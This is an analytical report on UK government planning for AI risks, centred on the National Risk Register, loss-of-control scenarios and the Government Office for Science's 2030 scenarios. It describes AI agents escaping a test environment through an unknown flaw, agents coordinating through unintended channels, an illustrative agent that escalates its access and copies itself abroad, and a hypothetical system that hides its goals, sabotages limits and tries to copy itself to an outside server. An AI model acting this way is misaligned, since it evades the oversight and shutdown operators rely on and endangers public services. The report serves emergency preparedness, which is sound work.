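The entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It warns that rapid advances could outpace safety measures and lists a wide range of harms. AI systems can make unfair decisions because of biased training data, and attackers can insert harmful data to distort what a model produces. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to create child sexual abuse material. Automation could reduce employment and therefore income tax revenue. AI could also worsen global inequality and increase energy use.

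Officials thought AI-enabled disinformation could soon increase mistrust in government, especially among people who had lost their jobs, and that open models could help less sophisticated attackers. They were unsure how many jobs would disappear in the longer term, and thought an arms race might then make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

A diagram connects AI to seven other risks through effects such as more convincing misinformation and more powerful technology companies. Only two of the seven are acute risks, and both are attacks in which someone uses AI as a tool: a cyberattack, and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

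The entry has no scenario in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Its sources on what AI systems could do date from 2020 and 2023, before agents could work on their own for hours. The government can now update an acute risk whenever new evidence arrives, but it classes AI as a chronic risk and plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The public account of AI risk may therefore change slowly.

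The UK Government also suggests an exercise for businesses and other organisations that combines several chronic risks into a short story. In its example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks more frequent and severe, while a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms unable to defend themselves. Participants work out what might follow over periods that can extend to 20 years or more. The exercise could help a company find weaknesses, but it doesn't cover who would take charge in an emergency.

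### The seven risks added in 2026

The UK government names seven additions in its guide to the July 2026 register. It discusses three of them under the heading "technology and AI", though mainly as examples of dependence on vulnerable technology.

| New risk | Reason or context in the guide | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector | Makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch |
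| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | Dependence on vulnerable systems | Makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch |
| Other disruption to data infrastructure | Dependence on vulnerable systems | None stated |
| Digital resilience failure | The global IT outage of July 2024 | None stated |
| Interference in democracy | Threats to democracy | None stated |
| Serious disruption to the criminal justice system | New pressures on essential services | None stated |
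| Accidental damage to the national gas network | New pressures on essential services | None stated |

AI's role in the first two rows comes from the guide's general remark about cyberattacks, which the guide does not link to either entry. In the guide's descriptions, none of the seven entries has an AI system as the hazard itself.

The number of new risks is slightly uncertain. Defence Online and Infosecurity Magazine both include a cyberattack on police systems, which would make eight, but the guide does not. Officials may have counted it as one of the register's linked scenarios or as a change to an existing risk.

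AI could also worsen some risks in which the guide gives it no role. In July *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026) warned that realistic deepfakes could divide communities and reduce trust in public institutions, which is relevant to interference in democracy. But the report put AI in a section on longer-term challenges.

### The February answer

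In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios for AI loss of control. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. In his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), he said the government keeps all the register's risks under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He pointed out that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

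Jarvis also disclosed that the science department's AI Risk Register "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios". He said it covered the full range of AI risks to the country, including those to national security, defence, the economy and society.

This is more than ministers told the Lords committee in 2024, when it asked for a public register and learned only that the internal one covered immediate and catastrophic risks. But the contents are still secret. Outsiders don't know how many loss-of-control scenarios there are, how much harm officials assumed, whether anyone estimated a likelihood, or which department would respond. They also don't know whether any of these scenarios is in the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

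Another written question concerned how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, gave no definition in his answer of 5 March (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan 2026). He wrote that many experts took the possibility seriously, and described the AI Security Institute's research on it and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals. In a second answer that day, he included "very rapid progress" among the possibilities the government was preparing for.

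In April, Siân Berry and three other MPs also wrote to the government, asking it to add risks from Britain's lack of digital sovereignty to the register (Berry, 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*). Digital sovereignty here means control over the technology a country depends on. British officials may be unable to switch off a dangerous AI system if it runs on foreign companies' models and servers, although the letter was not about AI escaping control.

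### What changed after the summer

The government's tone changed after the AI incidents of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described agents that had worked for hours or days with little human involvement. One had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels their operators had not intended. Narayan warned of a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI's capabilities grew faster than the means of controlling it.

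The government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The statement did not give the split between them or mention the National Risk Register.

Narayan noted that all the incidents had happened in testing or development, sometimes because people had set up the environment wrongly or given the agent an impossible task. He thought that existing security measures and thorough monitoring by the people running the agents "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he also noted that the organisations the agents broke into had met their own countries' cyber security standards, which had not been enough to keep the agents out.

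By October the Cabinet Office was describing loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This partial definition was very wide and could cover both an agent that hides one forbidden action from a monitor and one that nobody can shut down. In a speech the same month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to keep humans in charge of machines and said the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table.

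On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was close to a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control. By then, ministers were describing loss of control as a national danger and funding a response, but the public register still had no entry for it.

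### The case for an acute entry

An entry in the register would give the risk a lead department, as every registered risk has one. It is now hard to tell who would deal with an AI agent that spread through hospital computers. In February the science department held the scenarios. In September the minister responsible for AI made his statement through the Cabinet Office, and in October the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were still working out how to respond to such incidents.

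The government might later hold an exercise for a runaway AI agent, as it does for other risks. In 2025 it rehearsed its response to a pandemic, in what it calls the largest national exercise of its kind. In 2027, according to Defence Online, ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days practising their response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. An AI exercise could show, for example, whether anyone in government knows whom to call at a foreign cloud company outside office hours, and whether the company would have to obey.

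A public entry would also let the water companies, councils and hospitals that cannot read the AI Risk Register see its assumptions and prepare for them.

The summer's incidents also fit the official description of acute risks as "discrete, time bound events", at least in their timing. A single agent can break into a system overnight even though AI may develop over decades, just as a slowly changing climate can bring a sudden flood.

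Each department must now show how chronic risks make its acute risks worse. But this requirement covers chronic risks as described in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose AI entry does not discuss loss of control. A department could comply fully while considering only criminals, terrorists and hostile states that use AI.

Outside government, two groups have treated AI failures as emergencies to prepare for. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report on Britain's readiness by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The centre found that the risk of major incidents was growing as AI became more powerful and more widely used. Its examples, disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors, are broader than loss of control, so they support better AI emergency planning in general more than they support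 this entry. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, deals with loss of control directly. It recommends that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and make systems secure from the design stage.

### The case against

Ministers have not published a detailed argument against an entry, but the way the register works suggests several.

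The hardest problem is deciding what the entry would describe. "Loss of control" could mean anything from an agent deleting the wrong files to human extinction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it found in November 2026. An entry written before anyone settles these questions might give planners false precision. Before Covid-19, officials prepared for the wrong pandemic partly because they relied too much on one detailed scenario.

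It may also be more useful to treat AI as a possible cause of many other risks, since the UK government already plans for the consequences that different risks share. A town without drinking water needs tankers whether a hacker, a broken pump or an AI agent cut off the supply. In July 2026 the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, warned that a wholly distinct system would lead people to see resilience as a separate task instead of part of all their work. Both were talking about emergency planning in general, but a separate entry for AI could similarly lead other departments to stop thinking about it.

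This is a good argument about the consequences of a loss of control, but it is weaker on the response, because general plans for water shortages or power cuts don't cover an AI system that might copy itself to another country during repairs. Someone has to find and stop every running copy, and check that the computers used for the repairs are not affected.

Scoring would be difficult too, but the register already includes very uncertain risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government put the likelihood of the new digital resilience failure risk anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five bands. So uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave a risk out if officials can describe the event.

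### How much control is lost

Researchers at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, tried to make such a description possible in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). They found no agreed definition of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether people could regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report's definition involves having no clear way to regain it. A bill in the US Senate would include any system that goes beyond what its operators intended in a harmful way. Definitions from other industries did not help, because carmakers use the phrase for a skid and cyber security officials use it for leaked personal data.

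The researchers collected 12 concrete scenarios from earlier work and graded each from 0 to 100 on two measures. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguished three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that US officials use for a national-level event.
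- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues treat the boundaries as approximate and did not estimate how likely any scenario was, but their distinction is still useful to planners. The summer's incidents were probably deviations, since they did limited harm and people could stop them. A national register doesn't need an entry for every such case. Strict loss of control would leave nobody to carry out an emergency plan, so governments can only try to prevent it. An emergency entry is most useful for cases between these two, in which a country suffers serious damage but can still recover.

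The UK register also has no separate score for persistence, meaning how hard an event is to stop, though this partly determines how much harm follows.

### An illustrative entry

The following paragraph, written as an illustration, shows what a bounded loss-of-control scenario might look like. It does not come from any official document, and all its figures are assumptions.

> A British company uses an AI agent, built on an open-weight model, to maintain software for hospitals and water companies. One Friday evening the agent cannot finish an update with the permissions it has. It exploits an unknown flaw to get more access, rents servers in three countries and starts copies of itself there to continue the work. The copies change settings they were never supposed to touch, and computers fail at 20 hospital trusts and two water companies. The company notices on Sunday and shuts down the original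 agent, but the copies keep running. It takes ten days to find them all and six weeks to restore every service. Thirty people die because of delayed treatment, and the total cost is £3 billion.

On Stix and colleagues' severity scale, damage of $1.4 billion scores 62 and $555 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so £3 billion, or about $4 billion, would score about 65. The event counts as "bounded" rather than a "deviation" because finding the copies took ten days. If the company had stopped the agent on Friday night, before it started any copies, the same fault might have cost almost nothing.

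A department that tried to turn this paragraph into a register entry could complete only some of it:

| Part of the entry | Can officials fill it in? | What they might write |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Not clearly | The Cabinet Office, the health department and the department responsible for science could each have a claim |
| Deaths | Roughly | 30, which is "limited"; earlier failures of hospital computers offer some evidence |
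| Economic cost | Roughly | £3 billion, which is "significant"; earlier cyberattacks and IT outages offer some evidence |
| Essential services | Yes | Up to six weeks of disruption to hospitals and water supplies |
| Security, public behaviour and international relations | Partly | Expert judgement, especially about how other countries would react to rogue agents on their servers |
| Assessment period | Disputed | Two years, as for attacks, or five, as for accidents |
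| Likelihood | No | No defensible figure |
| Confidence | Yes | Very low |
| Response plan | Partly | Existing plans for restoring services; no established way to find and stop copies abroad |

The impact boxes are easier to fill than they look, because the damage is to familiar things such as hospitals and water systems. The overall score would probably be at least "significant", since it depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

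Likelihood is much harder to estimate. Analysts can't use their method for attacks because it depends on the attackers' intent, and nobody in this scenario intends any harm. They also have little of the past data they would use for an accident, since the incidents of 2026 provide only a few cases, none nearly as damaging as this scenario. Nobody outside the companies knows how many times agents have run without trouble, so analysts can't work out how often even the smaller failures happen.

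The score could also depend on the period chosen. Suppose the chance of this event is 1% in the first year and doubles every year as agents become more capable and more common. The chance of at least one such event is then about 3% over two years, in the middle band for likelihood, and about 28% over five years, in the highest band. The assumed doubling may be wrong, but a rising risk is plausible. In his September statement, Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

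Officials could still publish the scenario, its expected impacts and a response plan, and leave the likelihood blank until they have better evidence. They could list it as a linked scenario under digital resilience failure rather than as a standalone risk. This would keep it close to the existing plans for restoring computers and add the missing work on finding and stopping the agents.

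## The Government Office for Science scenarios for 2030

Officials who cannot put a likelihood on an AI emergency can still plan for AI by describing several different futures and checking whether a policy would work in each. In 2023, the Government Office for Science, which Dame Angela McLean heads as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote five such scenarios for 2030. It replaced them with a new set in June 2026.

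The office's scenarios, unlike a reasonable worst case, contain no death tolls and almost no sums of money, so nobody could place them on the National Risk Register's matrix. They are more useful for earlier decisions, such as whether a public service should depend on an AI system that one foreign company controls.

### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science worked quickly in 2023 because it wanted results for the Bletchley Park summit that November. It published short versions of the scenarios in October, but the full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), did not appear until April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed.

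They began with 27 factors that might shape AI by 2030, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which are important but very hard to predict. For each one, the office described two plausible extremes:

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight | AI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
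| Access | Large technology companies own most systems and control their use | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, and many people run their own systems |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | People use AI in new settings before anyone has fully tested it |
| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life | AI is part of many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and adopt conflicting rules | Countries share resources and align their rules |

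Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 possible futures. To reduce the number, the office compared each extreme with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. There are 40 pairs of extremes from different uncertainties, and rejecting any one pair removes eight futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

This step can remove too much. The experts thought that people and businesses were unlikely to trust systems with safety problems, and none of the five final scenarios combined very low safety with heavy use. The 2026 set includes this combination, in an arms race where governments rely on a dangerous system anyway.

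Thirteen futures remained, and the experts voted for those they found most diverse and interesting. The office turned the top five into stories and scored each uncertainty from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source agents cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
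| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised systems replace workers, and the public turns against AI | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems lead to widespread fraud and other misuse | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One company's system seems able to do almost anything, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

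Choosing scenarios by a vote for variety gives planners a good range of problems, but it doesn't identify the most probable or most harmful futures. A future that most experts expected might have lost the vote because it seemed too ordinary.

### What officials thought could go badly wrong

The short versions of the scenarios appeared in the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a discussion paper that also covers existential risk. Officials concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, although many experts considered one highly unlikely. Four months later, the Lords committee called it "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years. The two statements are compatible, but the first gives officials a reason to keep looking for the threat.

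The office described three routes to a catastrophe or worse. In the first, a system that can improve itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people, who cannot correct it or switch it off. In the second, one company gains such a lead that its model controls several essential systems, which then fail together. In the third, people gradually hand over control until they depend on systems they do not understand.

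Experts also named five abilities that would make these outcomes more likely if an AI system had them: acting independently, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, recognising its own situation (for example, that it is being tested) and improving itself. There were no agreed tests for any of them. By late 2026 at least two had appeared in some form. Agents had coordinated with each other, and models had become better at recognising tests.

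The experts' estimates of when the first artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would. The Government Office for Science warned that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so. It also thought the term was a distraction, since a system could be dangerous even if it remained worse than people at many things.

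### The revision of June 2026

The first set of scenarios was out of date by 2026, as its writers had warned it might soon be. The Government Office for Science published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), on 15 June. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the science department, and 13 government bodies took part in workshops. Outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Michael Wooldridge, who had been the Lords committee's specialist adviser.

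The office kept its general method but made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. A company can use AI everywhere and still keep its staff, for instance by producing more with the same number of people. The office also renamed "safety" to "security", which covers both whether AI systems act as intended and how much harm malicious people do with them.

The five scenarios follow three paths for AI's abilities. Progress slows in the first two, continues at roughly its recent rate in the next two, and accelerates sharply in the last.

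| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is good for security and cooperation, but for labour displacement it means that AI replaces many workers. The scores only place a scenario within the range the office considered plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for adoption means that people use AI widely, and a 5 for security allows for some malicious use. The scores are also approximate. An appendix gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.

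In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current designs reach their limits. Share prices of AI companies fall that year, which holds back British growth without causing a recession. Businesses use AI cautiously for legal and social reasons, and job losses mostly affect junior staff in a few sectors.

*Augmented Growth* is the favourable scenario. AI can do most of a remote office worker's job, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. Wages and public services improve, and overall unemployment is stable. Developers have made their systems safer in response to earlier accidents, and allied countries have agreed on safety standards but struggle to check who is complying.

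AI is equally capable in *Transformation Economy*, but companies use it to replace people. British unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Much of the profit leaves the country because two American companies dominate the market. Meanwhile, the government collects less income tax and spends more on welfare.

Both scenarios in which progress continues at its recent rate have security scores of 4 or higher. But in the same report's evidence section, officials wrote that human-level abilities would "likely precede robust alignment solutions", meaning reliable ways to make AI act as its operators intend. By that reasoning, the most natural scenario for steady progress would have a low security score, but the set includes no such scenario. Departments that want to test a plan against steady progress and unreliable AI have to write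 that scenario themselves.

### Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates AI research, and each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. From 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They learn continuously, rarely make mistakes and can pursue a goal for any length of time.

The American government and the country's leading AI companies control these systems in partnership. Britain, as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gets limited access several months after Washington, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. The rivalry is as tense as the Cold War, and countries take greater risks because falling slightly behind could leave them unable to defend themselves against a cyberattack.

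The security score is 1 because the leading system acquired unintended goals during training, and its operators don't know about them. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its independence. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but incidents seem isolated, fixes seem to work, and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to check. Under pressure from the arms race, people dismiss the remaining concerns and put the system in charge of critical functions.

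Unemployment rises above recession levels even though the economy grows as fast as in the boom after the Second World War. Most of the gains go to people who own assets. Large firms run with very few staff, and the remaining managers nearly always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. These careless approvals are also a security risk, because each one gives the system more room to pursue its own goals.

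The UK benefits from heavy investment in AI infrastructure, but it has lost much of its influence abroad and cannot compete with the two leading countries.

In Take-Off, the system has not caused a disaster by 2030. Officials mention one only in their outlook to 2040, where the system might disrupt national infrastructure, use its cyber or scientific abilities to cause harm, or manipulate powerful people to keep or gain power. In the most extreme case, this would threaten humanity's existence. The scenario therefore describes a country in great danger but not yet in an emergency, and it gives a hospital or water company little to prepare for.

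The scenario also shows why warning indicators are difficult to design. In Take-Off, officials see isolated incidents followed by successful repairs, which is also what they would expect to see if the system were becoming safer. Records of how well the system behaves would therefore be poor indicators. It would be more useful to track which essential services the system runs and whether people could still run them without it. The Government Office for Science asks departments to work out for themselves how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure.

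### Open Frontier

Open Frontier, the other scenario with a low security score, has much less capable AI. Progress slows after 2028 because an international conflict disrupts the supply of computer chips. The best open-weight models almost catch up with the closed ones. Businesses choose the open models because they are cheaper, the value of the leading American developers falls, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the US and Europe.

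Outside experts can examine these models more closely, and they make some progress in getting them to act as intended. But it is easy to remove the models' safeguards and hard to monitor who uses them. Criminals and governments run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers are generally ahead of defenders. Malicious users could also exploit the models' scientific abilities to cause serious harm.

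In this scenario, operators occasionally lose complete control of a system through sabotage, unintended goals or a chain of failures among several agents. Some of these rogue systems have run vast numbers of copies of themselves, gathered resources, avoided shutdown, become more capable over time and caused service outages.

The effects on employment are moderate. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who generally find other work but often for much lower pay. Health and education lose few jobs. AI raises productivity considerably. Countries such as the UK depend less on American companies, but Western regulators have little power over the Chinese systems that much of the world uses. Hostile states frequently disrupt critical infrastructure with AI-enabled cyberattacks.

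This scenario is probably the most useful of the five for emergency planners, because it contains events that a response team could prepare for and doesn't depend on AI that is smarter than any human. Officials had changed their minds about this since 2023. The closest scenario from that year, "Wild West", was mainly about people misusing AI for fraud, espionage and political interference. Uncontrolled agents appeared in the 2023 set alongside very advanced AI.

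The AI incidents of summer 2026 gave some support to the new view, though they were far smaller than those in Open Frontier. AI was still progressing quickly, and the best-documented cases involved models from leading developers during tests. Agents can therefore go out of control without a slowdown or the spread of open models, so a department should not treat that danger as specific to this scenario.

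The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that such incidents had damaged trust, and that AI would not spread through the economy without that trust. This matches part of the Open Frontier scenario, in which security concerns deter many organisations from using AI. The scenario still has a middle score for adoption because other businesses accept the risk.

### No British policy

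In both sets, the office assumed that the UK government would take no new action on AI before 2030. In 2023 it called such inaction implausible, but it made the assumption so that officials could use the scenarios to test new policies. If a scenario already included compulsory licences for AI developers, an official could not use it to find out what difference licences would make.

The scenarios are bleaker than forecasts would be, so a reader who mistakes them for forecasts will be too pessimistic. Leaving countermeasures out of the influenza scenario had a similar effect before Covid-19. The risk is smaller here because the office tells departments to add their own policies and see what changes, though anyone who reads only the scenarios will miss that step.

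The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Other governments act freely in the scenarios, and in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries help establish international safety standards. The UK is one of the five, and its ministers could hardly agree to such standards without making policy. Augmented Growth therefore seems to include some of the government action that the office meant to leave out.

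### No likelihoods

The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely any scenario is. It argues that this kind of uncertainty differs from risk because more data or calculation would not resolve it. The real future will also probably mix elements of several scenarios, so a single probability for each would mean little.

Leaving out probabilities makes it harder to ignore an unwelcome scenario on the grounds that it has only a 5% chance. It also avoids the false precision that the peers criticised in the national risk assessment in 2021. Officials can look for measures that help in every scenario, and in 2023 the office identified three: reducing bias in AI models, improving people's AI skills and working more closely with other countries.

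Expensive measures that help in only one scenario are harder to decide on. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £10 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. It is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 1% chance of happening. A minister who decides either way is implicitly judging whether the chance is above 1%. Without an official estimate, departments can make very different judgements without noticing. That would undermine the office's hope that the scenarios will give the whole government a common starting point.

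Other organisations have also used scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four, which focus on how quickly AI itself advances or slows down. British departments could combine such scenarios with numerical forecasts, as the International AI Safety Report does.

### One good outcome

The office deliberately left a favourable scenario out of its 2023 set. Most of the experts thought that governments would have to act to control the risks, so a future without new policies could not be comfortable. The office described a positive future separately from the five scenarios.

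Scenarios in which AI mostly goes wrong suited officials who wanted to test their plans against trouble, but did little to help them judge the harm of being too cautious. A rule that prevents accidents might also delay a useful medical treatment, and nobody would notice that delay in these scenarios. Members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios for the office also found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

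The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. The scenario also suits backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. But a department under pressure to show economic benefits may treat this pleasant scenario as its plan and leave the other four for others to deal with.

Unpredictable Advanced AI was the only 2023 scenario to combine the highest scores for capability and access with the lowest for safety. In it, intelligence services learn in 2030 that terrorists are trying to develop biological weapons with open-source AI. The office merged this scenario into Take-Off, because both dealt with AI that pursues unintended goals, and replaced it with Augmented Growth. But in Take-Off the leading developers have stopped publishing their models, so the new set has no scenario in which anyone can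 download the most powerful kind of AI. Open Frontier does cover a weaker version of the problem.

### How departments use the scenarios

The office says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. It recommends three exercises: backcasting, imagining a sudden shock (such as the failure of safety checks that governments and developers had agreed on), and stress-testing a policy against all five futures to look for where it fails.

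To take an invented example, a health official might propose that every hospital be able to work for three days without AI. This would be cheap in Slow Burn, where hospitals use little AI, and most valuable in Open Frontier because of the outages and cyberattacks. It would be hard in Augmented Growth, where many workers can no longer do their jobs without AI, and in Transformation Economy, hospitals might have lost some of the staff they needed. The policy could fail in Take-Off, where three days of manual work would not remove a hostile system from the national infrastructure. The official would learn that the policy depends on regular practice and spare staff, and would have to decide whether to pay for both.

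The only detailed case the office has published comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to its own field. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the adapted scenarios were credible, and analysed the transcripts for common themes. It then revised the scenarios and compared their effects on patients, staff, equality and the health and social care systems.

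The project appears to be the one described in Stotles' contract notice *DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*. The department paid the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash £50,000 to find gaps in the health system's readiness and propose two or three actions. The aim was to get the most out of AI without becoming too dependent on foreign suppliers.

The department used only three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would be very capable, because it thought the important question was how the UK would use and govern it. That assumption is a judgement about likelihood, of a kind the Government Office for Science had declined to make. The department may well be right about capability, but its choice also excluded Open Frontier, the scenario with the most AI-related outages and attacks on infrastructure. This is a serious omission for a health service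 that WannaCry disrupted in 2017.

Press coverage of the new scenarios was mostly descriptive. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises the scenarios and the recommended exercises without quoting any critics. The office made the most specific criticism itself, in its list of limitations. It says it concentrated on technology and politics, and suggests that departments may need to add effects such as loneliness, inequality and less satisfying work. It was also unsure whether there would be enough energy and computing power for the widespread use of AI that several scenarios describe.

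The office also acknowledged that it had generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption. Cost, law or public distrust could keep adoption low even if AI became very powerful. None of the five scenarios describes that future, because adoption is at least 4 wherever capability is 3 or above.

### A lower limit that AI passed within months

That gap became more important in the autumn of 2026, because AI had already gone beyond part of what the office considered the minimum for 2030.

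The lowest capability score is meant to describe AI that is still substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. AI with a score of 1 can support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In Slow Burn, AI still has difficulty producing original ideas in 2030, and skilled people remain better at open-ended work.

On 6 October 2026, less than four months after the office published this, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many difficult tasks. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

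Ten days later an internal Claude model found the core of a surprisingly fast method for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Anthropic states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that the model did this with no human input. The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on to show that other problems were hard.

People were more involved in some of the other results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. He said in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that the model "far outpaced" him near the end. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim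 hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

The 3-SAT result alone contradicts the office's wording. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI cannot produce the central idea of a breakthrough by itself in 2030, but a model did so more than three years before that date. Progress could still slow in 2028, but models would keep the ability they already have.

The results come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models more effectively. They do not show that AI has passed the whole lower limit. The office listed mathematics among the fields in which AI far outperforms experts on its middle path, but not on its slow one. The models' poor results on Epoch AI's own work suggest that the slow path is still a fair description of AI in other fields.

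The length of tasks that AI can complete leads to a similar conclusion. On the slow path, AI in 2030 completes software and similar tasks that take an experienced person days. METR's estimate of up to 27 hours already falls within that range. On the middle path, tasks take a person a month or longer. If a working month is 160 hours, models would reach that length in about nine months at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 18 months at the older doubling time of seven months that the office cited. Either way, they would get there by mid-2028, around when progress slows in Slow Burn.

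This was the second time AI had overtaken the office's lowest case. In AI Disappoints, the equivalent scenario from 2023, AI still struggled with multi-step tasks in 2030 and usually needed close supervision. By June 2026 the office was describing agents that planned and completed long tasks with little human help, so it raised its lowest case, though not by enough.

Slow Burn is no longer suitable as a low estimate of future AI capability, especially for departments that deal with research, cyber security or defence, but it remains a reasonable account of slow adoption. Even when a model can prove a famous conjecture, it can still be unclear who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and a cautious council can still decide to keep its existing software. Planners could keep the low scores for adoption and job losses, and set capability at the level of the best existing models or higher. This would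 also add the missing scenario in which AI is very capable but little used.

They would then have to reconsider the security score. Slow Burn scores a 4 partly because defenders generally keep up with attackers, which is less certain if AI can discover new methods of attack. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind newer forms of encryption. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the current US standards, but expected it to improve. Officials who had planned the government's move to new encryption around Slow Burn would have had little reason to expect such a discovery before 2030.

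## The Commons Treasury Committee and an AI-driven financial shock

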